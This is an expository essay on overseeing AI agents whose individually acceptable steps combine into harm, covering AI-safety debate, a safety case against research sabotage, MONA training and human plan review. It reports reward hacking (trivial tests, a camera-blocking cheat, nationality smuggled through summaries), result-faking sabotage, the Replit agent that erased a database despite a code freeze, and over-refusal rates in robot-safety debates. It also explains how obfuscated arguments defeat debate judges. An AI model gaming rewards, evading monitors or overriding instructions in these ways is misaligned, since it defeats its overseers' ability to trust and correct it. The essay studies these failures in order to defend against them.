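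Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they ran debates between people at OpenAI, mostly about puzzling physics questions. A dishonest debater could make several true statements that together gave a false impression, and the honest debater could dispute only one of them. To fix this, they let debaters also dispute whether the statements together supported the answer. Under the same rule, a critic debating an agent's plan could dispute the inference from the steps to the plan.

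Another solution is to debate what the steps would lead to instead of whether each is acceptable. Irving and colleagues show how two debaters, Alice and Bob, can settle what a long simulation would produce. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until only one step is left. A dispute about a 32-step plan would take five halvings. If the question were whether customers' details will have left the company by the end, the debaters would have to state at each midpoint which files contain those details, so an effect of steps 4 and 27 together would show up in the descriptions between them. The judge might finally have to decide whether step 27 sends a file that both sides agree contains the details. These descriptions serve the same purpose as the conditions between steps in Hoare's proofs.

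But the method works only if the same steps always lead to the same result, and an agent's plan may depend on how colleagues and customers respond. Somebody also has to judge whether the outcome is acceptable.

### The customer-feedback plan, debated twice

In a debate over the whole plan, a critic and a defender argue about whether carrying it out would be acceptable. The critic may object to any combination of steps, or to something the agent would do if things went differently, but must say what harm would result. The defender may deny that the harm would follow or point to another step that prevents it. This version is an illustration that builds on proposals by Irving and colleagues and by Barnes and Christiano, not a published protocol.

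The example from Dhodapkar and Pishori, in which an agent summarises customer feedback and shares it with the team, needs a written plan before anyone can debate it. Suppose the agent proposes this one:

1. Search the company's database for recent feedback.
2. Read the customers' emails.
3. Copy the useful passages into a working file.
4. Write a summary at the top of the working file.
5. Send the working file to the team through the company's external email service.

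Suppose first that the critic can object only to individual steps, and the judge considers each step in isolation. The critic objects that step 2 exposes personal details to the agent, and the defender answers that nobody can summarise emails without reading them. The critic objects that step 3 makes a second copy of those details, and the defender answers that the copy stays on the company's own system and the agent can delete it. Finally, the critic objects that step 5 sends company information through an outside service, and the defender answers that the user asked the agent to share the feedback and that the team receives all its email this way. All three answers are reasonable, so the judge approves the plan.

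If the critic can combine steps, it needs only one objection. Step 3 puts customers' own words into the working file, with their names and phone numbers, and step 5 sends that file. The defender might reply that the team will receive a summary. The critic can then quote steps 3 to 5, which all mention the file, and the judge can see that the customers' words go out with the summary. If the plan had included a step to delete those words before sending, the defender would have pointed to it and probably won. If the step had only removed names, the two sides might still have argued about customers who can be identified from what they describe.

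A careful judge reviewing only step 5 might have refused it after checking what the file contained, but that check would mean considering steps together, because the information is in step 3. The critic's advantage is that it has a reason to check every time.

Debate also shifts the search for problems from the judge to the critic. No judge could check every combination of steps in a 30-step plan, but checking the one that a critic names may take only a minute. Irving and colleagues express this difference in terms of computational complexity. They prove that if the judge can check short claims reliably and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. They regard this as an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

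A human judge might misjudge even a good objection. Irving and colleagues worry that people believe arguments that fit what they already think. They also imagine a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. Such a judge could still rule on steps 4 and 27 of a plan if the critic presented them together. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges when the correct answer is known.

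In other experiments, with both human and AI debaters, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but not when they and the judge had much the same information, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). An overseer usually knows less than the agent about the files and systems involved, which resembles the cases where debate helped. The benefit may be smaller when the debaters and the overseer can all see the same short plan.

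### Obfuscated arguments

If the critic finds nothing wrong with a plan, the judge has to decide how strongly that supports the plan. The original proposal treats a debater's failure to refute an argument as good evidence for the argument. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this rule with an *obfuscated argument*, which divides a false conclusion into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false.

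Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one does but can't say which, and so has to guess which interval to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides that interval again. If the honest debater guesses wrong at any point, every later claim is true and the dishonest debater wins.

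The same thing can happen with a plan, even without any advanced mathematics. Suppose that an agent's plan is in fact harmful and the defender makes two claims:

- The working file will contain no names.
- If the working file contains no names, the plan is harmless.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The first is false if the file will contain names, and otherwise the second is, because the harm must come from something else. A critic may have good reason to think the plan is harmful, perhaps because similar plans have often gone wrong, but if it doesn't know whether the file will contain names, it can't tell which claim to attack. The defender can split either claim in the same way, using some other fact that neither side knows. After ten rounds the error is in one of 1,024 small claims, and a critic who guesses will find it about once in a thousand debates.

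The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because many sound arguments are long too. Inspecting a single part doesn't help either, because that part will almost certainly be true whether or not the whole is sound. The judge could instead refuse to treat an unanswered argument as proven. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, notes that judges might then be able to decide only when one side has positively proved its case, and that this gives up some of the power of the original method. For a plan, the defender would have to prove that no harmful combination of steps exists, which requires the huge search that debate was supposed to avoid.

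Three researchers on the 2026 paper had earlier avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check. In the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This protects the honest side, but it removes the main saving in effort from narrowing the dispute. Obfuscation is also a problem for amplification, because a tree of workers can divide a task into questions that none of them can answer.

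### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, answers the question and divides the claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
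3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed procedure works out what those probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's first probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with it, for larger rewards each time.
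6. When the claims are small enough, a person judges one directly, and the rules compare the verdict with the estimator's probability.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80%, the prover gains points in proportion to the 50-percentage-point gap. The estimator is therefore penalized for contradicting itself, and if it is consistent but wrong, it is penalized when a person makes the final judgment.

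This changes what happens with an obfuscated argument, because the estimator can report that there is an error without having to locate it. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, it will gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing.

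The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can win with a good argument. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is *stable*, a condition explained below, then on all but a small share of questions its expected score is at least a known positive amount against any estimator. *Soundness* means that a prover gains nothing on average by being dishonest. For every prover there is an estimator, using not much more computing power, that keeps the prover's average score close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time can therefore expect only about 70% of the score an honest one could get. Soundness holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

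These guarantees hold only on average over many debates, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting an estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The computation the estimator needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each division. One factor in the formula is 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

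The fixed procedure in step 4 matters most for plans. The theorem assumes that the procedure turns correct answers to the subclaims into the correct answer for the whole claim. In the researchers' basic example, checking that a long computation was carried out correctly, the procedure accepts the whole if both halves are correct, which is sound. Using the same procedure to decide whether a plan is acceptable would assume the composition claim. If a plan's steps were each acceptable but jointly harmful, an honest estimator would give the plan a 5% chance of being acceptable and each step nearly 100%. The procedure would conclude that the plan was almost certainly acceptable. The prover, having claimed that 5% was too low, would gain almost the full reward, and the estimator would lose points for a correct estimate.

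To avoid this, the subclaims have to cover how steps combine. The prover could divide the claim by type of harm instead of by step, much as Leveson's method starts from what must never happen. For the customer-feedback plan, the subclaims might be that no customer's details reach anyone who shouldn't have them, that the agent deletes nothing the company needs, and that the plan does no other harm. Each is about the whole plan, so a harmful combination makes at least one false. The last is the hardest to judge because it covers every harm the other two leave out.

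### Arguments that are too delicate

Completeness requires stability because an argument's conclusion may be very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance. At 98% each, it has a 13% chance. Nobody can reliably tell a 99% claim from a 98% claim, so an estimator could cut the conclusion's probability by almost two-thirds without giving any estimate that looked unreasonable.

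Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε, however the mistakes on different subclaims are related:

each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε ⇒ the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

An argument with a small ρ tolerates mistakes. One example is the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. When 100 subclaims must all be true, ρ is 100. In the worst case, a 1% chance of error on each could mean that some subclaim is always false.

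For the same reason, plans with some margin for error are easier to debate. Suppose an argument has five levels, with four subclaims at each level. If it needs all four subclaims, ρ is 4. If it survives one false subclaim but not two, ρ is 2. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels, which is 4^5 = 1,024 in the first case and 2^5 = 32 in the second. By this measure, the new method does no better than picking subclaims at random when an argument needs all of them. A plan that includes a backup and a final check may therefore be worth defending this way, while a plan in which every step has to go right may not be.

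An earlier preprint of the paper contained an error in the main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true considered separately, and requires the argument to tolerate small changes in them. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. The new definition has to allow for every way errors on different subclaims might occur together or separately, which is why the condition above includes the phrase "however the mistakes on different subclaims are related".

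If the prover has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, even if both debaters know the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The prover needs only one stable argument, so training should push it to look for one. They also suggest treating precise and uncertain claims differently, for example by requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for the rest. Similarly, developers could have a monitor check stated rules about an agent's data or payments and use debate for harms that no rule covers.

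Rejecting a good plan may leave something dangerous in place, whereas rejecting a good answer usually does little harm because the person who asked can look elsewhere. For example, an agent may have to take a website offline for an hour to install a security fix, using a plan that works only if it completes twelve steps in the right order. The judge may reject the plan because the argument for it is so delicate, which leaves the website open to attack.

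Whether debate is worthwhile also depends on how many good plans the judge rejects. Suppose 95 of 100 proposed plans are good and 5 are harmful, and after debate the judge rejects all 5 harmful plans and 40 good ones. The company benefits overall only if a harmful plan does more than eight times as much damage as a good plan does good. That may well be true of plans that involve customers' records, but probably not of plans to tidy a spreadsheet.

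### A safety case for a research agent

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, then sends out a report like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

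Debate happens at two levels. While the agent works, debaters argue about every action, for example over whether it is the right next step for answering the research question. The company regularly retrains the agent on the results. When the paper is finished, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, for example over whether it contains untrue claims. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

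Their argument can hold even if some actions are bad, as long as the agent makes few mistakes and serious sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent is likely to manage before the reset. If the agent takes 2,000 actions and an average of 0.5% are bad, it will take about ten bad actions. The argument may succeed if sabotage requires 50 bad actions, but not if it requires five. To be cautious, the researchers assume that each mistake does as much damage as possible. They call a setting *low-stakes* if a few mistakes can do only limited harm.

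Counting bad actions misses the harm that a series of acceptable actions can cause together. Suppose the agent tests a useless method 40 times, making small, sensible changes each time, and then reports the one result that looks good. If the test has a 5% false positive rate and the attempts are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will look successful. Each attempt might be a reasonable next action, and every sentence in the paper might be true. The number of bad actions could be zero or one, and the paper would still mislead its readers. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating individual actions reduces this kind of risk somewhat, but that other methods might be needed to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors".

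A critic who can cite the whole trajectory could object simply that the agent ran 40 tests and reported one. The checker's debate might also reveal this, particularly if the question is whether the paper is informative, but only if the checker can see the records of the other 39 tests.

The sketch would also need changing for an agent that deals with customers. In the sealed data centre, debate affects the agent's later behaviour through retraining, and a single bad action does little harm in the meantime. An agent that deals with customers could send an email full of their details before retraining corrected it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, where the stakes are higher, developers might train on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, though they aren't confident this would work. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", partly because they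 don't know how to make sure that the debaters use their best arguments in training, and because it isn't clear how often real questions have stable arguments.

### Experiments with robot plans

*MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) also tested debate on robots that follow household instructions. Several language models argued about whether an instruction, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, was dangerous. Another model, the critical agent, scored each argument on its logic, its evidence, its clarity and the risks it identified. The debaters revised their answers until they agreed, or decided by majority vote.

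The system refused 92% of the dangerous instructions, and the robot carried out 73% of the safe ones. A single model prompted to reason about safety refused 85% of the dangerous ones but succeeded on only 32% of the safe ones because it refused so many of them. Performance dropped sharply when a weaker model did the scoring, even if the debaters were strong.

The debate took place before the robot had a plan, so the debaters couldn't have found a harmful combination of steps. They also weren't rivals who stood to gain from exposing each other's mistakes. The results suggest that arguing about a danger can help models stop refusing harmless requests, but they aren't a test of debate over plans.

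*PlanGuard* (2026) addresses the question more directly, although it uses a trained safety classifier instead of debate. The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe plan for each of 50 ordinary tasks. In the unsafe plans, every subtask looked safe on its own, but carrying them out in order created a physical danger. The classifier judged each plan in two ways: as a whole, and one subtask at a time, with the plan rejected if any subtask looked unsafe. Judging the whole plan gave a higher F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The gain was 6.5 points for the smaller version of the classifier and 15.0 for the larger one.

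The subtask judge saw only a picture of the room before the robot had done anything, so part of the gap may exist because it didn't know what earlier subtasks had changed. Still, the model did better reading the whole plan once than reading it piece by piece, even without a critic to point out the danger. A critic is worth adding if it finds dangerous combinations of subtasks that a single reader of the whole plan would miss, and testing that would require running both on the same plans.

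## Removing the agent's incentive to combine steps

Debate and monitors are meant to catch a harmful plan after an agent proposes it. Developers can also train the agent so that it gains nothing by arranging steps into such a plan. The overseer still judges one step at a time and doesn't have to get better at spotting harmful combinations.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014, four years before his paper on amplification. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he starts from the worry that if machines pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. His alternative is an agent that doesn't aim at an outcome at all. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he defines it by the quantity it maximises:

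V(*a*) = how good the human operator would consider action *a* to be, on reflection

A goal-directed agent instead scores outcomes with a utility function and takes whatever action it expects to lead to the best one. Suppose a company wants an agent to keep the number of errors in its log low. A goal-directed agent might switch the log off, because the count then stays at zero. An approval-directed agent would do so only if the operator, after thinking it over, would consider it a good action.

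Christiano also thought that people would find it easier to judge actions than outcomes, since an overseer who scores outcomes may have to evaluate everything an action ever leads to. He later replied to Yudkowsky that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, which fits the same approach.

In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. *MONA* calls the method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because it trains the agent to be short-sighted and has the overseer look ahead on its behalf. One of the researchers, Rohin Shah, had defended amplification against Wentworth. In an online discussion of the paper, a member of the team traced the idea back to Christiano.

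### Steps that pay only together

In *reinforcement learning*, developers reward an agent for what it does and adjust the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. In *multi-step reward hacking*, as Farquhar and colleagues define it, an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total.

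Suppose a programming agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its developers reward the agent if the program passes those tests. The agent can get the full reward by writing tests that almost anything would pass and then writing a useless program. The useless program would have failed proper tests, and the easy tests earn little reward until the agent writes a program that exploits them.

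This definition covers only steps that interact in their effect on the agent's reward. It leaves out steps that combine to do harm without earning the agent any reward, as when the invoice agent paid a supplier twice.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because of what it maximises. It trains the agent to choose, at step *i*, the action with the highest expected value of

*r_i* + γ*r*_(*i*+1) + γ²*r*_(*i*+2) + ... up to the last step

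where *r_i* is the reward for step *i*, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Every term after the first gives the agent a reason to prepare the ground for later steps. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

*r_i*^I + *r_i*^A

The first term is the immediate reward for the step, which is often zero until the task is finished. The second is the approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan if the overseer can see at each point why the next step is worth taking.

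The following scores are invented, but the weights come from one of the experiments, in which the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for tests | Score for program | Ordinary training: what counts at step 1 | MONA: what counts at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.08 + 1.0 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

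Ordinary training favours the trivial tests and MONA favours the thorough ones, even though the overseer gives the same verdicts in both cases. The overseer marks the trivial tests only slightly lower and needn't know what the agent could use them for. Giving a verdict on every step therefore doesn't prevent multi-step reward hacking if training adds the steps' scores together.

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. In a diagram with an arrow from each decision to whatever it affects, the agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, such paths run from the current step through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count for the current step, so the only paths run through the current state to the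 immediate reward and the approval. This result follows almost directly from the objective. Because approval still counts, the agent can still gain by making a step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. They scored each step the same way under both methods, and the only difference was whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

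In the first setting, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the quality of the programs with a better set of tests hidden from the agent. Because Gemini already programmed well, they told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

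After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden tests, where the MONA agent did better despite earning lower rewards. The MONA agent had also tried the cheating strategy at times, but its training didn't reinforce that strategy. Well before the cheating was obvious, the two agents were already writing different tests. For a problem about capitalising the words in a text, the ordinary agent tested almost nothing but single words, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

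In the second setting, the agent had to summarise an artificial loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent passed nationality from the first step to the second and scored above that limit, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

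The third setting was a toy game on a 4×4 grid, which allowed longer series of steps. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then push both into the hole.

Here the researchers based the approval on how well a program that played as intended would do from each position. They then varied the horizon, which is how many moves ahead the agent's training counted. When it counted only one, as in MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent blocked the camera. Random errors in the approval made the agent play worse, and it then needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors the researchers found a horizon that gave good play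 and no cheating. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more it needed, the longer the safe horizon was. Developers of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This is evidence that MONA changes what the agent is rewarded for and doesn't just keep it from discovering that blocking the camera works.

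### Why approval can't depend on results

An overseer who waits to see how a step turned out, hoping to judge it better than by forecasting, can give the agent a reason to influence what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. They had a language model that they did not train further read the agent's summary and make the decision, and they used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer gain anything from its own later step, but it soon learned to write summaries that led the other model to the decision that matched the applicant's nationality, because the reward for the first step again depended on that decision.

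The researchers rank the ways of setting approval from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Which steps it rewards |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer did the rest | Steps in plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Steps the predictor expects to pay off, perhaps for reasons the overseer would reject |
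| Finishes the task and uses the score | Also steps that steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Also most hacks that work in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish for real | The same steps as ordinary training |

They think the second method will often be the right one, and used it in the main experiments with language models. The third can fail because traders in a prediction market on the loans might notice that a summary revealed the applicant's nationality, and bet that the agent would score well. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders had bet that way.

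One author would allow a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

### Objections and replies

MONA requires the overseer to score the preparatory step at least slightly below the honest one. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Filan (2025) doubted that this could be taken for granted. If the overseer scored tests only for correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and they are also shorter and simpler to write. Lindner replied that training would then favor neither kind and the model would probably keep its initial habit of writing sensible tests, though the team never ran that experiment. He thought the MONA agent avoided trivial tests mainly because the model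 scoring them gave slightly higher scores to thorough sets, although its instructions asked only about correctness. He considered this realistic because a person would also find ten copies of the same test odd. But many preparatory steps look like ordinary work. An overseer might well score saving customers' records to a working file as highly as any alternative.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training doesn't remove long-term plans, because the overseer's forecast can reintroduce them. In Filan's account of his example, an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well without noticing that it would be propaganda for AI, the approval rewards the opening of a propaganda book. The theorem allows for this, since the agent still has an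 incentive to influence the approval. In the online discussion, one of the authors argued that unfairly winning a person's approval is clearly easier for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. That is a good reason to prefer MONA to rewarding results, but it doesn't show that overseers will judge single steps well enough.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that "there are no guarantees". The steps that look best to people one by one might still lead to a disaster. An agent might also have picked up goals that differ from its reward, and choose a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. The training gives it no reason to do so, but doesn't prevent it. The paper argues that an agent that stumbles on a hack is much less dangerous than one whose training searches for hacks, because strategies that look good and turn out badly are hard to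 find by chance. This is convincing for elaborate schemes, such as blocking a camera to score twice, but less so for a harmful pair of ordinary steps, such as copying private data into a file and later sending the file.

Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. Developers therefore can't assume that changing the horizon always trades safety against performance.

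Most accidental interactions between steps also remain. The agent in the customer-feedback case gains nothing by leaking the records, so there is no incentive for MONA to remove. In some cases, MONA could make accidents harder to train away. One example is the agent that deletes the original backup before verifying the copy. If the developers penalise the agent when the verification fails, ordinary training passes some of that penalty back to the deletion, and the agent can eventually learn the right order. Under MONA, the agent learns this order only if the overseer foresaw the danger and marked the deletion down. But if MONA works, training gives the agent no incentive to find combinations that get past the overseer. The harmful combinations that remain should then be mostly accidents, which are easier to write rules against.

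The method is not designed to prevent single bad steps. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test's input and returned the expected answer, which needs no preparation. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long programs. They argue that an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than over ten, and that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix. This depends on how much the agent can do in one step. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage. They say this may severely restrict a far more capable AI system, though how much is unknown.

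Under MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. If a programming agent writes a script that reads a file, copies it and uploads it, and runs the script with one command, the whole script is a single step, and MONA rewards the agent for making it look as good as possible. Very small steps are also a problem, because the overseer can't easily say what a single click contributes. One of the authors suggested that an agent operating a computer might take perhaps 100 small actions in each step.

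### The cost in good plans

An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would make such a move difficult to achieve, perhaps impossible. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules determine exactly who has won. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the measure.

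The agent can still become better than the overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would earn from that point on, an agent that perfectly maximises the MONA objective earns at least as much as the expert. If the approval reflects the best possible play, the agent's play is optimal. Both results assume that the overseer can accurately score each position, which is much more than most people could do for an agent's work.

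The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They meant it for systems that people can no longer check well. They also warned that training an agent to satisfy an imperfect monitor might only teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. MONA may therefore be worth its drawbacks sooner where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

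MONA has had little testing since. The team had also tried an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. One author said the team had tried more realistic tasks but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models, and that most of the team had since moved on. The paper's evidence from language models therefore comes from two-step tasks.

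In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, returned to the game with the camera. Heath first confirmed the original team's results for neural-network agents from the released data, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%.

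The original approval came from a program that already knew how to play. Heath replaced it with one that had to learn from examples, as a real overseer's model would. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended play and to cheating, and the difference between these estimates became the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may be due more to the weak training than to MONA.

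## Reviewing the whole plan before and during execution

MONA gives an agent no reason to look for harmful combinations of steps, but ordinary steps can still combine badly by accident. Someone therefore has to judge the whole series, either by reading the plan before the agent starts or by following its actions as it works.

### What approval of a plan covers

The converse of the composition claim, that every step of an acceptable plan is also acceptable, holds in a limited sense if the plan fixes every action exactly. For example, taking a website offline for an hour is bad on its own, but an overseer who approves in advance a plan to do so to install a security fix has accepted the hour offline as part of that plan. That acceptance lapses if the agent takes the site down and then doesn't install the fix.

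Hardly any written plan is that exact. Suppose an agent that arranges travel proposes this one:

1. Find a morning flight to Oslo on Friday.
2. Book it with the company card.
3. Send Marta the itinerary.

The plan leaves out the exact parameters of each action. The company may employ two people called Marta, and the agent may type the wrong Friday into the booking form. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 paper on what agents can and can't yet do, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in an action's arguments. The plan also leaves out contingencies. If the morning flights are full, the agent might choose Thursday evening and add a hotel, or pay for business class. And it leaves out whatever the agent learns later. If the Oslo office sends a message that the meeting has moved to Monday, the agent could follow the plan perfectly and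 buy a useless ticket.

A written plan therefore matches many possible trajectories, and approving it is safe only if

every trajectory that matches the plan is acceptable,

or if the overseer has good reason to think the agent will choose one that is. With just five ways of carrying out each of the three steps, there are 5^3 = 125 trajectories, and the user probably imagined one. A more detailed plan leaves fewer. "Book the 07:10 flight for £180" leaves only one, but it stops being possible as soon as the price changes, and the agent then has to come back to the user or depart from the plan.

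UT Austin's lecture slides treat an approval as covering one exact effect in one exact state, so an agent must return to the person if either changes. In one exercise, a person has approved an agent's plan to publish grades for 120 students, but a single score changes before the agent publishes them. The agent has to stop, because it would now publish something the person did not approve, and then report why it stopped, what it found and what it proposes to do instead. The slides illustrate the danger of looser permission with a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. A user had repeatedly told an agent to freeze the code, but the agent changed the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, without anyone having seen the exact change first.

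Being this strict about every action would be too burdensome, so the slides sort actions by their consequences. The agent may read files and make local, reversible edits without asking. It notifies someone when it creates a shared draft, and it needs approval for the exact action before sending an email, publishing grades or releasing software. Deleting data requires approval from two people.

Because this approach still judges one effect at a time, an overseer could approve both of the invoice agent's payments. Each request would show the right supplier, amount and account, but a plan that listed both payments would make the mistake obvious. An overseer can use the plan to check how the steps combine, then check the exact content of each action that matters. The plan alone does not authorize the agent to fill in the details as it likes. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*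 (2026) says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

### How well people review plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied what changed when users took part in an agent's planning and in its execution. The 248 participants worked with the agent on six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan of steps and substeps, then carried it out one action at a time in a simulated environment.

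Users who took part could improve the results by repairing a flawed plan or correcting a mistake during execution, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Taking part was also mentally demanding, made people less confident in their decisions, and did not teach them when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution, so users still needed to monitor execution even when the plan was good.

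Participants in the study could not lose real money, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. The agents were also much weaker than today's. Better agents will write fewer bad plans, but the bad ones may be harder to recognise, so it isn't clear how newer models would change the result.

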